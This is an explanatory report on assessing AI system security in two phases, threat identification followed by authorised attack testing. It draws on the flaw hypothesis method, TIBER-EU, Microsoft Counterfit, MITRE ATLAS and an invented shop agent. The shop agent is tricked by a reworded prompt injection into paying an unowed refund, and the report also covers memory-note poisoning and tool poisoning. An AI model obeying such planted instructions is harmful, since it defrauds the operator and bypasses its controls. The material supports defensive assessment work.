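# Two-phase security risk assessment of AI systems: identifying threats and controls, then testing the defences by attack

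## What is a two-phase security risk assessment, and where does it come from?

A two-phase security risk assessment examines how well an AI system would withstand attack. In the first phase, assessors study the system on paper and list what an attacker could target, who might attack, and which safeguards are in place. In the second, testers attack the system, with its owner's permission, to see whether those safeguards work. Many methods follow this pattern, but no single standard is named "two-phase". Here, "AI system" means one or more AI models together with the data, prompts, software, tools and people around them.

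In an invented example, an online shop runs an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop's security team reviews the design and sees that a customer could hide an instruction in an email telling the model to pay a refund the customer isn't owed. The developers have already added an input filter, a program that scans each email before the model reads it and blocks anything that looks like a command. The team records the filter as the safeguard and lowers its rating of the risk from high to medium. Two weeks later, a tester sends the agent such an instruction, and the filter blocks it. She rewrites it in Portuguese as a polite note from the accounts department. The filter lets the note through, and the agent pays the refund.

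### Basic terms

A threat is something an attacker could try to do to the system, together with the harm it would cause. Here, the attacker hides an instruction and the shop loses money. This threat is a prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in text that a model reads to try to make the model act against its operator's or user's wishes. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. The shop has at least two, since the filter misses some wordings and the agent can pay without anyone's approval. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. The filter is a control, and a rule that a clerk approves every refund above fifty euros would be another.

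Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The shop's team had rated it medium based on a filter that nobody had attacked. Teams record these judgements in a risk register, which lists the identified risks with their ratings, controls and owners.

The identification phase is done on paper. Much of it is threat modelling, the structured analysis of a system's design to find the threats to it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that threat modelling developed around software with known code paths and predictable inputs, and that many of those assumptions don't hold for AI systems. An analyst can still draw a diagram of the shop's agent and mark where outside text comes in, but it is much harder to predict what the model will do with that text.

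The adversarial phase, the attack on the running system, is called penetration testing or red teaming. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes penetration testing as gaining assurance in an IT system's security by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques (definition reproduced in LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*). In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker against a system. People who work on AI often use "red teaming" more broadly. Microsoft (2024) includes the search for unfair or ungrounded answers, which can occur without an attacker. This report uses the term in its security sense.

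In the identification phase, the assessors ask whether a control exists and should work, and in the adversarial phase they test whether it does. The shop's team had a reasonable answer to the first question but no evidence on the second.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Five kinds of attack come up throughout the literature:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, for example by padding a malicious file until a detector passes it as harmless.
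- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something false or harmful.
- Model extraction: the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy of it.
- Membership inference: the attacker works out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data.
- Prompt injection: the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, as in the shop's email.

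Unlike the other four threats, poisoning usually happens before the model is finished, so a tester who receives only the finished model can't stage it. An assessor has to look for poisoning in the records of where the data came from and who could change it.

### The flaw hypothesis method

The pattern is about fifty years old. In the late 1960s, "tiger teams" of testers broke into every commercial computer system they tried. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, a 1974 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood argued that any complex operating system needed testing to verify its makers' claims of better safeguards. They described the existing techniques as quite primitive, with people searching source material by hand for weaknesses.

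System Development Corporation, an American software company that tested its clients' computers, organised this reading into a procedure called the flaw hypothesis methodology. Richard Linde described it in a 1975 conference paper, *Operating System Penetration*. Weissman (1995) gives a longer account in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, where he calls the method his own and dates it to 1973. The method has four stages.

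The first is to hypothesise flaws. The team studies the design documents, then holds a session where everyone proposes attacks. Weissman lists ten productive places to look, starting with the flaws of similar systems. Another is the interface between two components, because organisations seldom make anyone responsible for designing it. The team records each suspected flaw on its own sheet. It then ranks the flaws by how probable they are, how much damage they would do and how much work they would take to check, and usually doesn't check the low-ranked ones.

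Next the team tests the hypotheses, mostly by reading the code and documents and reasoning through whether each flaw is there. A tester spends a few days at most on each one. Weissman compares these desk checks to physicists' thought experiments. Live tests take more resources, so he reserves them mainly for complex flaws and flaws that depend on timing, and he advises against running them on a computer in daily use. The aim is only to confirm that the flaw exists, since building a demonstration of how to exploit it takes time away from finding others.

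In the third stage, generalisation, the team asks why a confirmed flaw exists and whether the same cause has produced others. In a test of an IBM operating system, testers traced one simple coding error to a macro, a ready-made piece of code that programmers had used in many places, repeating the error each time. Testers also look for small flaws that do little harm individually but let an attacker break into the system when combined.

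Finally, the team recommends fixes, or measures outside the system where a fix is impractical. After the repairs, it tests again, because a patch can introduce new flaws.

In Weissman's two decades of experience with weakly protected systems, four people working for six months would typically write about 1,000 hypotheses, check the 400 or so with the highest priority and confirm 50 to 100, or at most one in four of those checked. These are round numbers from the method's inventor, but even with a wide margin of error, they suggest that a team making repairs straight from its list of hypotheses would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody could confirm.

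*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues) describes the opposite error, a control that looked right on paper but failed. A graduate class at the University of Michigan attacked the university's time-sharing system, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The computing centre had invited the students to do this and had given them the documentation and code.

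When a user's program called one of the system's own routines, it supplied a list of memory addresses where the routine should store its results. To protect the rest of memory, the routine checked before running that every address lay in the user's own part. But the list itself also lay in the user's part, so the first address could point to the entry holding the second. After the list passed the check, the routine wrote its first result over the second address, then wrote its second result to wherever the altered address pointed. That could be a protected area holding the user's privileges. By changing a single bit there, an attacker could turn off the protection system and go on to take over the machine.

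A simple test program confirmed the flaw, and the students found it in several other routines. Like the shop's filter, the check ran as its designers had intended, but they had not allowed for an attacker who changes the data after it was checked but before it was used.

Other controls held up well, including the file system, which withstood every high-level attack the students tried. Hebbard and colleagues report that the class found flaws at an increasing rate until time ran out, so the final count probably depended as much on when the term ended as on the state of the system.

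UC Davis still teaches the method. *Lecture 23* (2026) goes through its steps and uses the Michigan system as an example. The slides for *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) state that a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, whether or not the break-in succeeds.

### TIBER-EU

Weissman held that a threat needs opportunity, motivation and technical means, and that penetration testing deals only with the means. The flaw hypothesis method therefore starts from the system's design and gives little guidance on who would attack it or why, whereas assessments in European finance start with those questions.

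The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a guide to testing banks and other financial firms, and it also serves as guidance for tests that EU law requires of some of them. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming. A firm first picks the functions whose failure would seriously harm it. For each computer system that supports them, it sets at least one "flag", a goal the testers must try to reach, such as altering data in a payment system.

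An outside threat intelligence provider then spends about four to six weeks researching which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they work. It also gathers what an outsider can learn about the firm, including leaked staff passwords, software with known weaknesses and employees' social media posts. The provider uses this research to draft a broad set of attack scenarios, and the firm selects at least three. Together these must cover a service going down, data being corrupted and confidential information being stolen. One of the three may depart from what known attackers do, so that the testers can try methods not yet seen in use.

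The provider's report describes each chosen scenario from the first step to the last. The red team turns the report into a test plan that sets out the attacker it will imitate, the route it expects to take and the techniques that are off limits. It then attacks the live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, so the exercise also shows whether the staff who defend the systems notice an intruder and how they respond. The ECB sees this as the advantage over an ordinary penetration test, which examines technical weaknesses, often in a single system, and does not follow a targeted attack through a whole organisation.

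The testers can depart from the plan when something blocks them. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, and must log it. The ECB reasons that real attackers may ignore the law and have months to prepare, while testers must obey the law and meet a deadline. A leg-up weakens the test of the outer defences, because a flag that testers capture with that help is not evidence that an intruder could have got that far unaided.

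Here the paper phase directly determines what gets attacked. Money goes to testing the attacks this firm has most reason to expect, but the test may leave out an attacker that the research missed. The optional third scenario only partly offsets this.

### Microsoft's framework and Counterfit

The pairing reached AI in December 2021, when Microsoft released a security risk assessment framework for AI systems together with a new version of Counterfit, its tool for attacking them. Microsoft modelled the framework on the security risk assessments that engineers already knew, rather than invent a new process.

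Microsoft's framework provided the first phase, identifying threats and controls. It covered AI systems in production, from data collection and processing to model deployment, along with suppliers and plans for backup and recovery. For each step in building a system, Microsoft listed the threats and recommended practices. An organisation could compare its own practices with these, find the gaps and track its progress in closing them.

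Counterfit supplied the attacks. ITPro's *Microsoft launches open source tool Counterfeit to prevent AI hacking* describes the first release, from earlier in 2021, as a command-line tool for simulating attacks on AI systems that Microsoft's red team had already used on the company's own models. That version packaged two existing attack libraries and offered evasion attacks on models that work with tables, images or text. The December version added model extraction, inference attacks and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. Testers could use Counterfit with access to a model's internals or with only the ability to send the model queries.

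In the same announcement, Microsoft warned against "overreliance" on academic adversarial machine learning, the research field from which such attacks come. The company argued that securing models in that way alone oversimplifies the problem, because an organisation must also secure the supply chain and the management of the system. For example, a malware detector might withstand every evasion attack in the tool while a former contractor can still write to the folder that holds its training data. Attacks on the finished model will not reveal that access, but a reviewer who works through the framework's threats to data collection has a fair chance of finding it.

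Microsoft only loosely connected the two halves. It recommended using the framework alongside Counterfit and several other resources, but its announcement gave no procedure for turning a documented threat into an attack and no example of a system that had gone through both halves.

In 2024 Microsoft wrote that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but did not meet its needs for generative AI, because the underlying principles and the threats had changed. Counterfit's successor, PyRIT, grew out of scripts that Microsoft's red team began writing in 2022. PyRIT sends a prompt to the target, scores the response and uses the score to write the next prompt. Microsoft says its team used PyRIT on one of the company's Copilot systems to generate several thousand malicious prompts and evaluate the output in hours instead of weeks.

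As of March 2025, Counterfit's code had last changed in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. The catalogue lists changes to PyRIT's code as recently as September 2025. The framework has lasted longer than Counterfit, and Microsoft still had it on its documentation site in June 2026.

### Where one phase ends and the other begins

Real methods divide the work into more than two steps, and they divide it at different points. Weissman's method has four stages. The ECB's has three phases (preparation, testing and closure) and includes threat intelligence research in the testing phase, although this research takes place before any attack. *SAFEAI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American research organisation MITRE, describes identifying AI-specific threats, selecting controls and assessing them.

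The steps also overlap. Weissman's testers met every day to go over the flaws they had just confirmed, and each flaw could lead them to add new hypotheses or rank an old one higher. Under TIBER-EU, the intelligence provider can keep supplying the red team with information during the attack.

Desk checks are the hardest to assign to a phase. Weissman treats them as tests, which is reasonable for an operating system because a careful reader of the code can often work out what the machine will do. This works less well for generative AI, where Microsoft reports that the same input can produce different outputs and small changes in wording can also change the result. The team could have learned from the design of the shop's agent where the filter sat and what it was meant to catch, but someone had to send the agent multiple emails to learn how often the filter would miss.

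## How does the identification phase work?

The identification phase starts with the documents and people that can explain the system and ends with a risk register. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, divides threat modelling into four steps: set the scope, determine the threats, determine countermeasures, and check that nothing important is missing. A full assessment uses more steps and also rates each risk.

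| Step | What the assessors start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | Design documents, supplier contracts, interviews | A statement of what the assessment covers and who is responsible for each part |
| List the assets | The boundary, configuration files, code | An inventory in which every asset has an owner |
| Draw the data flows | The inventory, engineers' knowledge of the system | A diagram showing where untrusted input enters |
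| List the threats | The diagram, threat categories, catalogues of known attacks | Threats, each tied to an asset and a way in |
| List the controls | Policies, settings, code, interviews | Controls matched to threats, with the evidence for each |
| Find the gaps | The threats and controls side by side | Threats with a weak control or none |
| Rate each risk | The gaps, likely attackers, the cost of harm | A rating with reasons |
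| Write the register | The results of every earlier step | One entry per risk |

Teams often go back a step, because a new threat can reveal an asset that nobody had listed.

### Boundary, assets and data flows

Security reviews become difficult when the team treats "the AI" as a single component, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide from a non-profit software security foundation. The product is usually ordinary software built around models, data, prompts and tools, and different organisations may be responsible for different pieces.

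If the online shop rents its model from a provider, the provider runs the model and its servers, while the shop remains responsible for its own application, prompts, tool permissions and monitoring. If the shop ran a downloaded model, it would also have to check where the file came from and keep the servers patched. If it trained a model, it would also be responsible for the training data. Many products mix these arrangements, so the OWASP AI Exchange advises recording responsibility for each component separately.

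If the shop rents a model, the assessment must still cover the provider. The model has to process customers' emails in clear text, so personal data will exist unencrypted outside the shop. The assessors therefore need to find out where the model runs, how long the provider keeps inputs, whether it trains on them, and what it logs.

The inventory covers data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts, tools and credentials. For the shop, it includes the emails, the order database, the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model), the refund tool and the password for the payment service. It also reveals a shared folder of returns policies, which the agent searches when a customer asks about the rules. Copies belong on the list too, because a search index holds pieces of the documents it covers, and deleting a document doesn't automatically delete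 those pieces.

The team then draws a data flow diagram. In the notation Ditz and colleagues describe, a rectangle is an outside party such as a customer, a circle is a process, two parallel lines are stored data, and arrows show data moving. Dashed lines mark privilege boundaries, also called trust boundaries, where the rights to read, write or run things change. A circle can stand for a whole subsystem that has its own diagram on another page.

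People belong in the diagram too. Ditz and colleagues diagrammed the human oversight of an AI system, treating the overseer as a process that receives data from users, managers, an advisory board and the AI system itself. They found five privilege boundaries, any of which an attacker could try to cross to reach the person meant to stop the system.

For an AI system, the most important marks go on the arrows that lead into the model. Unlike most software, a language model may treat any text it receives as an instruction, including retrieved documents and the output of tools. The assessors therefore check whether an outsider could influence the text that each arrow carries. In the shop, outsiders can clearly influence the emails. They can also influence the order database, because customers can type a delivery note at the checkout and the agent reads that note when it looks up the order. The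 returns policies come from inside the company, but everyone in customer service can edit them.

### Generating threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six threat categories that originated at Microsoft. The name is made up of their initials. The assessors take each component or arrow in the diagram and consider every category in turn. Applied to the shop, this gives at least one threat per category:

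| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | Email intake: an attacker forges a customer's address, and the agent discusses that customer's orders with him |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Policy folder: someone rewrites the returns rules that the agent follows |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Refund log: it records the payment but not the text that led to it |
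| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | Order database: the agent tells one customer another's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Model: a flood of very long emails uses up the shop's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | Agent: a hidden instruction makes it pay a refund that the sender could not have issued |

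Security engineers call the last case a confused deputy problem, in which someone without the necessary rights manipulates a program that has them. The payment service accepts the request because the password is valid and the request is well formed.

STRIDE makes the team check every part of the system, but the threats they find depend on what they already know. An analyst who has never heard of membership inference, which is a form of information disclosure, is unlikely to think of it just by seeing "information disclosure" next to the model on a diagram. Evasion is harder to fit into a STRIDE category, because the attacker changes his own input and leaves the shop's data and code alone. Assessors therefore also use catalogues of known attacks.

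### Catalogues of known attacks

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic contains techniques for achieving that goal. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies.

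That version also added a maturity field, which records how much evidence there is that a technique works. The lowest level, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The levels above it are "demonstrated" and "realized". An assessor can work through the tactics in order, keep the techniques whose preconditions the system meets, and read the case studies to see how attacks unfolded elsewhere.

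The catalogue is growing fast. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped add or update material, including more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. EC-Council, a security training company, counts 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, but gives no date for the count. MITRE now publishes a new version every month, so a register should name the version the team used.

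*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by the American standards institute NIST as AI 100-2. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Within each, it groups attacks by whether they cause a loss of availability, integrity or privacy. Attacks through the supply chain have their own group, and generative AI has a further one for misuse. Each attack has an identifier. For example, indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through a document or other outside source, is NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy.

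An assessor who has written only "prompt injection could cause false refunds" can use the taxonomy's entries to notice that prompt injection could also leak orders or stop the service. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Filling in those details makes a threat specific enough to use, such as "a customer with no knowledge of the system prompt, able only to send emails, makes the running agent pay a refund." Vassilev and colleagues say that their taxonomy isn't meant to be exhaustive. NIST has also flagged an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so teams that copy identifiers should check for a corrected edition.

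The OWASP AI Exchange starts from the asset. Its matrix lists what an attacker could harm, such as the confidentiality of training data, then where the attack could happen and which threats apply there. Training data, for example, can leak through a break-in during development or through the answers of the finished model. A second table, the "periodic table", links each threat to controls. For systems that search documents, the Exchange adds questions that a team can answer from the design:

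- Can anyone besides trusted engineers add or change documents in the collection?
- Does the search respect the access rights that applied to the original documents?
- What does the system do when the search or an access check fails?

In the shop, the answer to the first question is yes. The last question is easy to overlook. If the agent answers from the model's general knowledge whenever the policy search fails, an attacker can bypass the shop's rules by making the search fail.

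The Exchange covers only threats to AI-specific assets and leaves threats to ordinary assets, such as a customer database, to other guides. A team that used it alone would miss threats such as a stolen staff password. Since the three catalogues overlap heavily, a small team might use the Exchange's questions to shorten the list of threats, the NIST classes to describe each threat precisely, and ATLAS to check whether anyone has carried out the attack.

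### What agents add to the list

An AI agent acts on what it reads, so the assessors have to go through its tools one by one. For each, they note what it can do, whose permissions it uses and the worst thing an attacker could do with it. A shop's developers may have told the model never to refund more than fifty euros, but a hidden instruction could override that limit. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises enforcing such limits in the surrounding software and denying access to every tool that the task doesn't need.

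It also lists the "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together allow an agent to leak data: an attacker can influence text that reaches the model, the model or a connected agent has access to sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The shop's agent meets all three, since it reads emails, looks up orders and replies to customers. Removing any one would block this route. The false refund needs only attacker-controlled text and a tool that pays money, so a team that checks for the trifecta alone would miss it.

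Attackers can target the tools themselves. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS entry on attackers who compromise a tool an agent already uses, for example by changing its description or redirecting its output. D3FEND's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers cases where the victim brings in a malicious tool from outside. Assessors should therefore find out who can alter existing tools and who can connect new ones.

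Memory allows an attack to cause harm later. Suppose the shop lets the agent keep notes on each customer. In March, an email causes it to write "manager has approved refunds without receipts" in a customer's file. In April, the customer sends a polite email asking for a refund, and the agent finds the note. The April email contains nothing suspicious, and the filter never scans the notes. The data flow diagram therefore needs an arrow from the model to memory and another from memory back to the model. The text that comes back deserves no more trust than the email that produced it.

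Faults can also pass from one component to the next. If a second agent reads the notes to prepare the monthly accounts, the false approval reaches a system that no customer can write to. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, argue that such interactions make failures hard to trace, because the component where the harm appears may not be the one that caused it. They therefore look at risks across the whole system.

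Assessors cannot list every attack chain. An agent with ten tools that takes up to five steps, using one tool per step, has 111,110 possible sequences, not counting differences in the text that goes into them. Assessors can instead look for steps that many attacks share. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and drew them as flows to find the choke points that attackers rely on. A control at a choke point can interrupt chains that the assessors did not list.

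### Checking the controls on paper

After listing the threats, the assessors list the controls already in place and examine each one. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, recommend a checklist that Barnard and von Solms published in 2000. It has four parts:

- Functionality: is the control present and working in the organisation?
- Correctness: did its builders implement it without errors?
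- Effectiveness: does its operation serve the goals in the security policy?
- Operation: do people follow the procedures that go with it?

The team can answer the functionality question for the shop's filter from its settings, and can partly establish correctness by reading the code and a few log entries. To judge effectiveness, the team has to compare the filter with its purpose. The policy aims to stop the shop paying refunds it doesn't owe, while the filter blocks text that looks like a command. An instruction can avoid looking like a command, so the team can see the mismatch before anyone sends an email.

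Breier and colleagues treat the first three parts as technical matters that a detailed inspection can settle. This is too optimistic about effectiveness when a control depends on how a model responds to language, at least if the team wants to know more than whether the control suits its purpose.

The operation question matters most when the control is a person. Suppose the shop adds a rule that a clerk must approve every refund above fifty euros. The policy exists and the approval button works, but the log shows that the clerk approves most requests within four seconds. Ditz and colleagues use four conditions from earlier research that help explain such a failure. An overseer needs enough knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. The clerk may see only the amount and not the customer's email. She may have no "refuse" button, or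 a target of two hundred approvals an hour. An attacker could also bribe or threaten her. The team can investigate most of this with interviews, screenshots and logs.

Comparing the threats with the controls reveals the gaps. The filter scans emails, but the model also receives text from delivery notes and the policy folder, so two of its three inputs are unfiltered. The refund log is also incomplete because it doesn't keep the text that led to each payment. For gaps that are the provider's responsibility, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends making the missing control a requirement for the provider and checking the evidence it supplies.

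### Rating likelihood and impact

The team estimates likelihood and impact separately. For likelihood, it considers who would want to attack, how skilled and well equipped those attackers are, and what access they need. Anyone can email the shop, and a false refund earns the attacker money, so the team raises its estimate. The ATLAS maturity level gives some outside evidence, although a technique that only researchers have used may still be easy to copy.

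When assessing impact, Breier and colleagues separate immediate harm, such as a refund, from later costs such as lost customers, lawsuits and fines, which may be larger.

A risk matrix puts likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each cell has a rating. The shop might call a yearly likelihood of 10 to 50 per cent "medium", harm between €10,000 and €100,000 "medium", and harm above that "high". The shop chooses these limits itself. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on the context.

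Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this method can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose that each year the shop faces a 45 per cent chance of losing €90,000 to false refunds and a 12 per cent chance of losing €110,000 through a data leak. The matrix rates the refunds medium for both likelihood and impact, which makes them a medium risk overall. It rates the leak medium for likelihood and high for impact, which makes it a high risk. A manager who fixes high risks first would therefore start with the leak, even though its expected yearly loss is €13,200, compared with €40,500 for the refunds.

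Cox argued that the problem is worst when frequent harms are small and rare harms are large, and that a risk matrix can then do worse than random ranking. Security risks often follow this pattern, with many small frauds and occasional disasters.

Defenders of matrices usually reply that they are for rough sorting and for getting people to discuss their judgements, and that more exact methods need figures nobody has. The shop has no records that would let it tell a 45 per cent chance from a 30 per cent one. This is a good reason to use a matrix to separate serious risks from trivial ones, but not to spend a budget strictly in the order of the ratings. A team can limit the harm from ranking errors by writing down the range behind each rating and treating neighbouring cells as ties. Cox himself asked that matrices be used with caution and with a clear explanation of the judgements involved.

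### Weighted scoring

In an early scheme from 2020, Breier and colleagues proposed a more detailed way to score an organisation's protection, which they illustrated with an invented organisation. They define 31 "evaluation factors", practices that protect a machine learning system. Seven concern data, seven the model, seven the environment in which it runs and ten general security controls. Each factor has three levels of quality. Labelling quality, for example, is at the lowest level if an outside firm labelled the training data and nobody checked the work, and at the highest if someone checked every label.

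The assessors give each factor an implementation score between 0 and 1. They also need three other sets of numbers:

- A base weight from 0 to 5 for how much the factor contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each has one weight for preventing incidents and another for responding to them, and these weights stay the same in every assessment.
- A mapping from 0 to 5 for how much the factor protects each asset.
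- A value from 1 to 100 for each asset.

For a given asset and security property, the calculation is:

relative weight of a factor = (base weight × mapping) ÷ (the sum of that product over all factors)

protection score of the asset = the sum over all factors of (relative weight × implementation score)

The example by Breier and colleagues has four assets, called A to D here, and three factors. The factors could be load balancing (spreading work over several machines), secured data storage and robust model training (preparing a model for manipulated inputs). To see how the scores behave, suppose that load balancing is missing (0), secured storage is half done (0.5) and robust training is complete (1).

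Take prevention and the confidentiality of asset A. Storage has a base weight of 2 and a mapping of 2, which gives 4. Robust training has 4 and 5, which gives 20. Load balancing contributes nothing to confidentiality. The relative weights are therefore 4/24, or 0.17, for storage and 20/24, or 0.83, for training. Multiplying them by the implementation scores gives 0.08 and 0.83, and the unrounded total is 0.92. The same steps produce the rest of the table:

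| Asset | Value | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 35 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| D | 75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Simple average | | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Average weighted by value | | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The organisation keeps its secrets fairly well but has done little to stay online. Availability scores even worse when assets are weighted by value, because the most valuable asset has the weakest protection. The team would repeat the calculation for incident response, giving six scores altogether. It can also vary one implementation score at a time to see which factors affect the results most and so need the most careful assessment.

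Breier and colleagues also estimate the cost of improving controls. They assume that costs rise steeply when an organisation first introduces a control, level off in the middle and rise steeply again near perfection. In their example, the full cost of the three factors is 57,000 units. The best ratio of cost to protection comes at scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which cost about 31,500 units by their formula. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, but the advice to bring several controls to a decent standard before perfecting one is sensible.

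A serious weakness of the arithmetic is that relative weights always add up to 1, however little the factors help. In the example, storage is the only factor that protects the confidentiality of asset D, and it does so weakly, with a base weight of 2 and a mapping of 1. As the only factor, it still gets a relative weight of 1, so asset D would score a perfect 1.0 for confidentiality if the organisation completed its storage controls. A high score can therefore mean that the assessors listed few relevant controls. The method allows minimum thresholds for factors and assets, but these catch low scores, not undeserved high ones.

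Breier and colleagues discuss attackers' motives and skills, but their formulas include neither these nor the likelihood of an attack. The result measures how thoroughly an organisation has implemented its chosen practices, so it can support a risk rating but not replace one. Cox's warning about false precision also applies, because the method multiplies judgements on a scale of 0 to 5 as if they were measurements.

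### Rating risks in agents

The 31 factors predate today's agents, and none covers prompts, tool permissions or an agent's memory. Adding factors for these would fix only part of the problem, because the method scores how well each practice protects each asset and does not trace how an attack moves from one component to another.

Ghosh and colleagues make a related criticism of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard for grading software flaws. They consider it suitable for security vulnerabilities in an AI system but insufficient for judging harm to an agent's users, because a flaw in one component can cause harm elsewhere. They propose assessing the system's risk by combining the risks of its components, including how one risk makes another worse.

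Rating components separately can understate the risk of an attack that combines them. In the shop example, a false customer note is likely but nearly harmless on its own, since it is only a line of text. Misuse of the refund tool would be costly but looks unlikely, because only the agent can call it. A team that rates each component separately might record two medium risks. But an outsider can easily write a false note that leads the agent to pay a refund, so this attack path has both high likelihood and high impact and needs its own entry in the register.

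Combining scores requires care because controls may not fail independently. Suppose an attack must get past three controls and each misses one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, multiplying the rates gives one success in a thousand attempts. But if all three look for the same suspicious words, an email that avoids those words gets past them all, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. The design documents can show whether controls share a method, and a team that finds they do should count them as little more than one control.

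The newest aid for judging likelihood is the ATLAS maturity filter that Cunningham and Dotter describe, which helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. It gives a team a common starting point for agent attacks that have little history, but the team cannot use it to determine how exposed a particular system is.

### Writing the register

The team ends the phase by writing one entry for each risk. Three entries for the shop might look like this:

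| Risk | Control and evidence | Gap | Rating | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an email causes a refund | Email filter: present, code reviewed, never attacked | Reworded instructions may pass; nobody approves payments | Medium | Head of customer service |
| Hidden instruction in a delivery note causes a refund | None | The filter doesn't scan the order database | High | Head of customer service |
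| An employee changes the returns policy the agent follows | Staff login: present, settings checked | Nobody reviews edits | Low | Operations manager |

The evidence column shows that the medium rating in the first entry depends on an untested filter, so any reader of the register can ask for the rating to change if the filter fails a test. The owner should be someone with the authority to pay for a fix or accept the risk, which often rules out the engineer who knows the component best.

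## How are the identified threats turned into adversarial tests?

Before the adversarial phase starts, the team rewrites each entry in the risk register as a claim that a tester could refute. An entry such as "hidden instruction in an email causes a refund" is too vague to test consistently, because it leaves open who sends the email, how often they may try and what counts as a refund. One tester could give up after two emails and another succeed on the thousandth, and both could report that they had tested the threat.

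### From register entry to testable claim

For the shop's first entry, the claim could read: "A customer who can only send emails can't make the agent pay a refund that the shop doesn't owe, even in 300 attempts." The team then fills in the details:

| Detail | In the register | In the test plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Nothing | A petty fraudster with a week to spare, no inside knowledge and a chatbot to help him write |
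| Access | Email | He writes to the public address and reads the replies, but can't see the system prompt or the filter |
| Goal | A refund | Any payment on a test order that doesn't qualify for one |
| Attempts | Nothing | 300 emails from up to ten customer accounts |
| Success | Nothing | The test payment ledger shows the money leaving |
| Conditions | Filter present | Filter on, with the same model version, prompt and tools that customers get |

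The team has to be able to check whether an attack succeeded. The agent's text may not show this, since the agent might promise a refund without paying it, or pay one without mentioning it. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, advises testers to look for the effect in changed records or triggered actions, which usually works better than scanning the model's text.

The risk owner should also decide before testing which results would be acceptable. Under OWASP's procedure, a system fails if the harm is too severe to accept, given how likely an attacker is to try that input. The team may count quick detection in the system's favour. If a clerk reliably notices false refunds and cancels them within the hour, the shop might tolerate an occasional successful attack, and the claim would then have to specify an acceptable success rate. If the money couldn't be recovered, a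 single false refund would refute the claim.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser version of this handover. Before an exercise, OpenAI's staff use threat modelling to choose the areas to test. Ideally, they pair each area with questions or starting hypotheses about what the risk is, who or what poses it and who would be harmed. This suits a model with thousands of possible uses, but the shop's agent does only a few things, so its team can be stricter.

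Ratings help testers decide which claims to test first, but they aren't the only guide. The shop rated the delivery note threat high because no control blocks it. One demonstration is enough to convince the owner, and a larger test with hundreds of attempts can wait until the fix is in place. The shop rated the threat from an employee who edits the returns policy low, but it did so on the assumption that staff are honest and careful. A tester with an ordinary staff login could find out in an afternoon how much damage one edit can do.

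### The coverage table

A coverage table links each threat to its control and to a test. Suppose that the shop has adopted the clerk's approval for refunds above fifty euros and enforces it in its payment software. The table might look like this:

| Threat | Control | Test | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an email causes a refund | Email filter | Send reworded and translated instructions to the public address | 300 emails |
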